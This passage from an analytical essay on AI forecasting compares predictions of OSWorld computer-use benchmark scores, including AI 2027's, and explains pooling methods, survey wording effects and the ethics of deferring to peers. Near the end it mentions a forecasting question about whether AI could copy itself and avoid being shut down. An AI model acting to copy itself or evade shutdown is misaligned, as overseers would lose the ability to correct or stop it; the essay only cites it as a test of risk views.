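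The two posts differ mostly because they were written at different times. The next table compares the record on each date with a straight-line interpolation between AI 2027's figures. The pace is the time the scenario allowed for reaching that record, divided by the actual time elapsed since 3 April.

| Date | AI 2027's path | Record | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-July 2025 | 57% | 45.2% | 39% |
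| 31 August 2025 | 65% | 60.8% | 84% |
| 3 October 2025 | 69% | 69.9% | 104% |
| 31 December 2025 | 80% | 72.6% | 78% |

The critic wrote just before a jump in the record and the defender just after one. In less than three months the pace went from 39% to 104%, and neither figure was a good guide to the end of the year. When grading a forecast in the middle of its period, it is better to use several dates, or to wait.

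The 78% is open to dispute, because including AGI-0's 76.3%, which may reflect training on the test, would raise it to 89%. The scenario's 80% also belonged to a model that the company had not yet released, and outsiders can't know the best score that any company had reached internally by December 2025. The scenario's public release in early 2026 is easier to check. The first verified score above 80% was Holo3's 80.4% on 20 April 2026, which fits if "early 2026" is also taken to run through the end of April.

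### The authors' own grade

In February 2026, AI Futures Project graded all of the predictions for 2025 in the scenario it had published. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress on measurable quantities ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. One of the authors confirmed in the comment section that the cutoff was exactly the end of 2025.

That figure averages very different things. OpenAI's annualized revenue of about $20 billion was slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the 85% the scenario predicted. Progress in how much AI speeds up AI research looked slow mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of the starting point, which they say arguably makes the grade too harsh.

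The overall grade also depends on the method of averaging. Averaging by category gave between 58% and 66%, while the 15 individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. AI Futures Project prefers averaging by category because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which would otherwise dominate the result. OSWorld's pace of 78% was faster than the overall 65%, so applying the overall figure to computer use would underestimate how close that forecast was.

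It is also difficult to grade a scenario as if it were a forecast. The AI 2027 team has said that its scenario was faster than the team's median expectation and close to the most likely single year for the main milestone. A commenter on *Checking in on AI-2027* explained that a story built from the most likely next step will usually run too fast, because a step can finish only a little early but can be very late.

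Suppose, as an invented example, that three steps must follow one another, and each takes two months with 60% probability and six months with 40%. In the most likely scenario, all three steps are quick and the work takes six months, but the probability of this is only 0.6³, or 22%. The median is ten months, with one slow step. A six-month forecast would therefore be too early 78% of the time, even if the forecaster judged each step correctly. It is unclear how far this applies to the OSWorld figures, because Kokotajlo and colleagues gave a single number for each date and no range.

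AI 2027 still did better than AI Digest's survey on the one OSWorld question they shared. Its forecast of 80% for the end of 2025 was 7.4 points too high, while the survey's 60% was 12.6 points too low. Against the original result of 66.3%, the survey was more accurate, with an error of 6.3 points compared with 13.7 for AI 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues also made their forecast more than two months after the survey closed, when they already knew Operator's score, so their smaller error is weak evidence of better judgment.

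### The 2026 survey

AI Digest and AI Futures Project repeated the exercise for 2026, with a survey that closed on 25 January. It covers benchmark scores, company revenues, how much AI speeds up research, and public opinion. OSWorld is apparently not among the benchmarks. AI Futures Project says that AI 2027 contains no predictions for the survey's benchmarks, apart from the time horizon for coding, because they didn't exist when the scenario was written. The scenario does contain two predictions for OSWorld, which already existed.

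Dropping it made some sense. The record was already at the human score and estimates of the ceiling were near 90%, so a question for the end of 2026 would have been largely about faulty tasks. But the 352 forecasts from the first survey now have no follow-up, so nobody can check whether people who were 12.6 points too low adjusted too little or too much. The survey closed five months before OSWorld 2.0 was released, so it could not include a question about that benchmark.

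## What disagreement among forecasts means

The median forecast for the best OSWorld score at the end of 2025 was 60% in AI Digest's survey and about 72% on Metaculus, while AI 2027 forecast 80%. The human score, which came from students, was 72.36%, so the first forecast put AI well below the human score, the second about level with it, and the third well above it. But forecasters can give different numbers without disagreeing about how fast AI will improve.

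### Why the forecasts for one day differed

| Possible cause | Test |
|---|---|
| Different questions or resolution rules | Restate each forecast as an answer to the same question |
| Different dates and information | Keep the earlier forecasters' pace of progress, but start from the later record |
| Different models of progress | Work out the pace each forecast implies, starting from the record at the time |
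| Different groups of people | Compare groups that answered the same question in the same weeks |
| Rounding and carelessness | Look for clusters of round numbers and impossible answers, and read the explanations |

The survey and Metaculus used the same question, so its wording can't explain their 12-point gap. But AI 2027's 80% was for a model that the public wouldn't get until early 2026. If the best public score in the scenario rose steadily from 65% at the end of August to 80% at the end of February, it would have been about 75% on 31 December, only three points above the Metaculus median.

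The 80% also wasn't anyone's stated median. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the team wanted a story as plausible as possible for its level of detail. They couldn't simply write down the most likely event at each point. If a very surprising event has a 3% chance of happening each month, the most likely outcome every month is that nothing happens, yet the chance of at least one such event in two years is 52%. Changing the scenario's dates was also a lot of work, so the team made few changes, although Kokotajlo's median had moved later by the time they published.

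The forecasts were made at different times, and the main event between them was the release of Operator just after the survey closed. The survey median implies a rate of progress, measured in log-odds, from the mid-December record of 24.5%. If respondents had assumed the same rate but started from Operator's 38.1%, they would have forecast 71%, close to the median of 74% implied by Manifold's prices in February. By June, however, progress had been slow for four months after Operator's release, and the same rate from May's record of 42.9% gives only 65%. New information therefore explains about five points of the 12-point gap between the survey and Metaculus.

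The rest of the disagreement could come from different models of progress. The next table shows how long the odds of success would take to double under each forecast, and how long they actually took from the same starting score.

| Forecast | Starting record | Forecast for the end of 2025 | Implied doubling time | Actual doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 24.5%, mid-December 2024 | 60% | 172 days | 126 days |
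| Manifold, February | 38.1%, 23 January 2025 | 74% | 155 days | 162 days |
| AI 2027, April | 38.1%, 23 January 2025 | 80% | 127 days | 162 days |
| Metaculus, June | 42.9%, 23 May 2025 | 72% | 124 days | 122 days |

AI 2027 and the Metaculus forecasters were eight points apart but implied almost the same pace of improvement. The survey respondents implied a much slower pace. They had seen a record score of 24.5% but had no evidence yet of how much a model trained for computer use would improve on it.

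The forecasts may also differ because different people made them. Epoch AI found that survey respondents who expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030 tended to give higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected this later. Both groups answered the same questions in the same weeks, so timing does not explain that difference. The survey and Metaculus forecasts were made months apart, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of the people from the effect of the date. Metaculus also had only 11 forecasters. If their individual medians had a standard deviation of 12 points (an invented figure), the group median would have a standard error of about 4.5 points.

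Rounding probably matters less. Someone who rounds to the nearest ten is off by at most five points, so rounding is unlikely to shift the median of 352 answers by much more than that. Carelessness is easier to find on the survey's other questions. Some respondents forecast RE-Bench scores above the estimated maximum of 1.82, apparently without having considered it. Epoch AI also checked the 33 explanations for forecasts of AI companies' revenue to see whether respondents had misread "annualized". Nine clearly used annualized revenue, two clearly used the total for the year, and 22 were too vague to tell.

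In longer-range surveys, the wording of the question can matter more than who answers it. For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2019 about when machines would do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median paid worker. They tried to predict the date by which each researcher saw a 50% chance of this happening, using the researcher's background and features of the survey. When they included both in the model, only the form of the question was a statistically significant predictor. Researchers asked for a date gave timelines 57% shorter than those asked for a probability, and AI Impacts' surveys found a difference in the same direction. It therefore helps to check that experts answered the same question before treating a difference between their forecasts as disagreement.

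### Spread between people and uncertainty about the score

Even if the 352 survey respondents had understood the question in the same way, the spread of their medians would not show how uncertain the score was. If they had all answered 60%, there would be no spread, but each might still have thought anything from 40% to 80% was quite possible. A reader who saw only the medians would think the outcome was nearly certain.

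Combining full forecasts accounts for both kinds of uncertainty. Suppose we pick one of n forecasters at random and draw a score from that person's distribution. If forecaster i has mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ, and μ̄ is the average of the means, the expected squared distance of that person's score from μ̄ is σᵢ² + (μᵢ − μ̄)². Averaging over all the forecasters gives

total variance = (1/n) Σ σᵢ² + (1/n) Σ (μᵢ − μ̄)²

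The total variance is the average of the individual variances plus the variance of the means. A chart of forecasters' medians shows roughly the variance of the means and leaves out the individual variances.

Suppose one forecaster expects a score of 55% and another expects 75%, each with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 8 points. Each forecast has a variance of 64. The means are each 10 points from their average of 65%, so disagreement adds 100, which is more than half of the pooled variance of 164. The pooled standard deviation is the square root of 164, or 12.8 points.

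This makes a large difference to the chance of reaching the human score. The first forecaster gives a 1.5% chance of at least 72.36%, and the second gives 63%. The average of these chances is 32%. Averaging the two means and keeping the standard deviation of 8 points would give only 18%. The resulting forecast would be as confident as each of the original two, but centered on a score that neither forecaster gave as their mean.

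Pooling makes sense when one of the forecasters is probably right and we don't know which. If the two have separate evidence and independent errors, combining their evidence should instead make us more certain. Averaging two such estimates, each with a standard deviation of 8 points, reduces the standard deviation to 5.7.

| How we combine the forecasts | Mean | Standard deviation | Chance of at least 72.36% |
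|---|---|---|---|
| Pool the two distributions | 65% | 12.8 points | 32% |
| Average the means and keep the old standard deviation | 65% | 8 points | 18% |
| Treat them as independent estimates | 65% | 5.7 points | 10% |

The gap between the two forecasts is a reason to doubt the 10%. If both forecasters had judged their own errors correctly and those errors were independent, their estimates would differ by 20 or more points only about 8% of the time, which suggests that at least one of them was overconfident. I would therefore use the pooled 32% unless the forecasters could explain what separate evidence they had.

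### Median, average probability and average log-odds

Often we have only each person's probability of an event, such as AI reaching 72.36% by a given date. The usual ways to combine these probabilities are to take their median, average them, or average their log-odds and convert the result back to a probability. The last method is also called the geometric mean of odds.

The next table shows all three for five invented forecasters. Four give 20%, 30%, 45% and 60%, and only the fifth forecaster's answer changes.

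| Fifth person's answer | Median | Average probability | Average log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 30% | 31% | 23% |
| 0.1% | 30% | 31% | 14% |
| 0% | 30% | 31% | 0% |

If one of five forecasters answers 0.1% instead of 2%, the average probability barely changes, although the answer is 20 times smaller. Averaging log-odds gives that difference more weight, which is appropriate if the forecaster has strong evidence but not if they typed a small number without much thought. With this method, a single answer of 0% makes the combined forecast 0%, whatever the others answered. The median does not depend on how extreme the lowest answer is, so it limits the effect of careless answers but also of good evidence that only one person has.

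For the two forecasters with means of 55% and 75%, averaging the log-odds would give a 14% chance of reaching the human score instead of 32%. The first forecaster's 1.5% strongly affects the result, but it depends on the far tail of an assumed normal curve. I would not trust that tail so much when the forecaster stated only a mean and a standard deviation.

Adamczewski ran into the same problem with AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers. Many respondents gave probabilities of exactly 0% or 100%, so averaging the log-odds did not work. Replacing extreme answers with milder ones avoids this, but the result then depends heavily on the limits chosen. In this data, limiting answers to between about 10% and 90% before averaging the log-odds gave roughly the same result as averaging the probabilities. Adamczewski considers those limits too severe, since the survey itself asked for dates at 10%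 and 90% probability.

Averaging dates is worse. When researchers were asked how long it would take for machines to have a 50% chance of being able to do every task, the median answer was 20 years, but a few enormous answers raised the average to 1,310 years. Adamczewski chose the median partly because it gives the same curve whether one combines the probabilities for each year or the years for each probability. The median also produced a narrower distribution than averaging the probabilities. Adamczewski has very low confidence that using the median is an improvement.

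### The case for showing the range of answers

Adamczewski is much more confident that a survey should show how widely its respondents disagree. AI Impacts' earlier charts showed the average curve, a few dozen randomly chosen individual curves, and a 95% bootstrap interval around the average. That interval shows how much the average might change with a different sample of researchers. It is narrow because the survey had so many respondents, and a casual reader could mistake it for the range of expert opinion. A band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire chart.

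Adamczewski shades the range covering the middle half of the individual researchers' curves. With the questions about tasks and occupations combined, the median researcher gave a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, but the middle half of the answers ran from 1% to 60%. For 2103, the median was 80% and the middle half ran from 25% to 100%. A reader who saw only the medians would miss that a quarter of the researchers put the chance of full automation by 2048 at 1% or less.

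The average forecast is sometimes one that almost nobody holds. When researchers estimate the probability that all occupations will be automated by 2080 or 2100, their answers form one large cluster near 0% and another near 100%. An average near the middle might still be a sensible probability for an outsider who can't tell which group is right, but it would be misleading as a description of what researchers think.

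Part of this range comes from the wording effects described earlier. Adamczewski acknowledges that a purist could therefore call expert opinion unstable instead of divided, but argues that a useful summary still has to combine the answers. Also reporting the range for each wording would show how much the forecasts still differ when everyone answers the same question.

A good summary of a benchmark forecast would give the pooled chance of reaching the threshold, the range containing the middle half of forecasters' medians, and the typical width of one forecaster's range. In the two-forecaster example, the pooled 32% could also come from two people who both said 32%. The other two figures would show that one forecaster thought the event very unlikely and the other thought it more likely than not.

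### Did either side forecast better?

In the 2025 survey, respondents who expected advanced AI soon did not score higher at forecasting benchmarks, so the survey gives no reason to give their views on advanced AI more weight. Epoch AI compared average scores on the five benchmark questions, where higher is better. Respondents who expected machines that could do every task by 2030 averaged −0.014, and those who expected them later averaged +0.059. The p-value was 0.39, which means that if the two groups were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 39% of the time.

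The groups may have differed in accuracy, but the test suggests that any difference was small. The 95% range for the later group's advantage, calculated from the p-value, is about −0.09 to +0.24, while individual scores on the leaderboard ranged from about −6 to 2.

An average over five benchmarks can also hide opposite errors. Higher forecasts would have helped on Cybench and OSWorld, where the overall median was too low, and hurt on SWE-bench Verified, where it was too high. If Epoch AI calculated these scores before the OSWorld result was corrected, using the corrected result would also favour people with higher forecasts, but the effect on the comparison is probably modest because OSWorld was only one of the five questions.

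A larger test began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In it, 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-term predictions) forecast wars, pandemics, AI progress and the chance of human extinction. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert gave a 6% chance of extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 1%. The two groups disagreed most about the risk from AI.

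The participants had four months to persuade one another, and the institute offered bonuses for persuasive explanations, but few changed their minds. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say this would be puzzling if the participants were Bayesians, who revise their probabilities methodically as they receive new evidence. They find it less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their views when the outcome is unlikely to embarrass them. In support, they note that strong believers in AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term.

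Participants commenting on the announcement gave more ordinary explanations for the failure to agree. One had often changed their mind in conversation but doubted they had ever done so in a comment thread. Another waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten the details of the forecast by the time it came. A third commenter pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The slow, written format of the debate may therefore explain the failure to agree as much as the arguments do.

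The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had an answer by 2025. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Forecasters' short-term accuracy was unrelated to their views of the long-term risks.

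The overall tie hides a clear difference on AI:

| AI result | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters and the experts were both too cautious about AI, but the experts gave the four actual results two to four times as much probability. Faster general progress in language models probably caused all four, so as evidence they are closer to one surprising event than to four independent ones, which together would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. The superforecasters did better on clean technology. For example, they forecast that hydrogen from renewable electricity would cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, while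 the experts forecast $3.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. The experts may have been better informed about AI, or they may have expected every technology to improve faster.

Combining forecasts improved accuracy more than choosing between the groups did. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but no more accurate than a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. The institute notes that many of the questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such algorithms.

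### Agreeing on the score but not on what it means

Two people can expect the same OSWorld score and still disagree by decades about when AI will do most office work. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher who co-founded the company Mechanize. Lifland's median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly everything people can, was around 2031. Erdil has publicly argued that AGI is several decades away. According to Epoch AI, a crucial difference between them is how strongly they take benchmark progress as evidence of progress towards AGI.

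*The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) gives a median of about 20 years until AI can do all remote work. Erdil prefers to extrapolate revenue trends rather than benchmark trends, arguing that no benchmark measures this ability and so benchmark trends can't show when AI will have it. Erdil estimates that wages for work that people can do remotely total roughly $20 trillion a year worldwide. NVIDIA's revenue would reach that level in seven or eight years if it kept growing at its past exponential rate, but Erdil expects growth to slow, as it did for internet companies. Their combined revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but has doubled at most twice since then after inflation.

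Erdil also doubts that AI will soon speed up its own development enough to change this. Better research software would still need experiments, which require computing power and data. Erdil therefore gives only about a 10% chance that, within the next decade, progress in AI algorithms will become ten times faster for several months without a large increase in computing power.

In Epoch AI's podcast *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, Erdil argues that AI has improved much faster at mathematics than at carrying out plans and adapting them. On the same podcast, Matthew Barnett describes using Operator for routine computer tasks. It kept rereading the same content and could get stuck when the next-page button wasn't labeled "next". Barnett thought a language model could have explained what to do if asked. Operator had a record benchmark score but was still of little practical use. *How to fully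 automate software engineering* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) makes the same point about programming, where models beat most engineers on narrow tasks but still needed close supervision.

Lifland and two co-authors also agree that there is an important gap between benchmark scores and practical usefulness, according to Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They dispute how large it is, and consider some benchmarks, including RE-Bench, important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research. Such automation matters more in their view of the future than in Erdil's. In the AI 2027 scenario, AI that can write all the code for AI research speeds up that research, and about a year later the resulting AI surpasses the best people at every cognitive task. In this view, progress can accelerate before AI is good at every office job.

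Two people can make the same forecast of OSWorld scores and still disagree about what those scores imply for automation. Erdil gave a 30% chance that AI would be able to do all remote work within ten years. Suppose two people share that estimate, and AI then reaches the human score on OSWorld. One thinks this result is twice as likely if automation comes within ten years as if it doesn't, and should therefore raise the estimate to 46%. The other thinks the result is equally likely either way and should stay at 30%.

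More computer-use scores would therefore do little to settle such a dispute. Revenue is a better test because Erdil named it in advance as the most reliable trend. It has grown faster than Erdil expected, and in the podcast Erdil calls this probably the most informative recent evidence and says it helped shorten the expected wait. AI Digest's respondents also underestimated revenue, forecasting about half of what AI companies reached by the end of 2025.

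Lifland and colleagues have since started using revenue too. AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses three methods to estimate when AI will be able to replace a leading company's software engineers, one based on revenue, one on the time horizon for coding, and one on the speed-up that AI gives programmers. It gives the most weight to the speed-up, partly because nobody knows what time horizon would be long enough to replace an engineer. So both sides now look at some of the same evidence, though they may draw different conclusions from it.

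The Forecasting Research Institute took a similar approach after its tournament, asking people worried about AI and sceptics what evidence would change their minds. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the sceptics generally found theoretical arguments unpersuasive but would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous abilities. One of the most useful questions was whether METR or a similar group would find, by 2030, that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. For computer use, forecasters could agree on a similar test in advance, such as whether an agent can handle a company's expense claims for a month with no more corrections than a human clerk needs.

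### When to move towards another forecaster

Philosophers debate what to do when an equally capable person with the same evidence reaches a different conclusion. David Christensen gives the example of two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads. Both are usually right, but one gets $43 each and the other gets $45. Before checking, neither has good reason to think that the other made the mistake, so each should become much less confident in their own answer. Adam Elga defends a general version of this conclusion, called the equal weight view.

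The same argument applies to two forecasters who have studied the same OSWorld scores and have equally good records. If one says 55% and the other 75%, being the person who said 55% is no evidence that 55% is right. Both should move towards the middle and widen their ranges. The tournament results support this in practice, since the participants' median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's.

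Thomas Kelly objects that the original evidence still matters after people discover that they disagree. If one friend added up the bill correctly and the other didn't, the numbers on the bill support the first answer, and splitting the difference ignores them. Forecasters therefore have a reason to recheck their calculations before averaging. Someone who gave a lower OSWorld forecast because they had misread the current record should correct the mistake, and the other person has no reason to lower their own forecast in response.

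Forecasters have more reason to hold their view when the people who disagree haven't seen the same evidence. A forecaster who had seen Operator's 38.1% on 23 January 2025 had no reason to move back towards the survey median of 60%, because the respondents hadn't known that score when they answered. The right response was to tell them the score and ask again. If they had still said 60%, their answer would have been worth taking seriously.

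Averaging forecasts can be too cautious when the forecasters have separate evidence. Suppose two people start at 50%, and each finds an independent piece of evidence that is three times as likely if AI will reach the human score as if it won't. Both now forecast 75%, so their average is also 75%. But their combined evidence favours AI reaching the score by odds of 9 to 1, which supports a forecast of 90%. Forecasters who agree exactly may therefore still need to change their forecasts after comparing their evidence.

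It can also be hard to tell who counts as a peer. Lifland and Erdil disagree about how much benchmarks show, whether AI research can speed itself up and how quickly revenue growth will slow, so each could reasonably doubt the other's judgment on the date. Elga accepts that people who disagree about many connected questions may have no reason to treat each other as peers. But anyone can use this argument to dismiss every critic. Forecasters' records on settled questions are a fairer test, and so far the groups that disagree about advanced AI have had similar records on short-term questions.

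Forecasters sometimes defer to one another, which makes their agreement harder to interpret. In AI Futures Project's August 2026 update, Kokotajlo estimates that AI doubles programmers' speed and that a 20-fold speed-up would mean AI could replace them. The gain over normal speed would have to grow from 1 to 19 times that speed, which takes 4.25 doublings. Surveys of Anthropic's staff implied that each doubling takes about 3.5 months, but Kokotajlo used five, partly out of respect for the views of Lifland and another researcher. The longer doubling time delays Kokotajlo's date for AI being able to replace programmers by about six months. Averaging that date with Lifland's would count Lifland's opinion twice.

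Kokotajlo also became slightly more confident because all three methods in the update gave nearly the same date. The methods use different evidence, but Kokotajlo chose the parameters for all of them, and the update acknowledges that the authors may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their existing views. Forecasters can reduce both problems by writing down an estimate before seeing anyone else's and publishing it alongside their final one.
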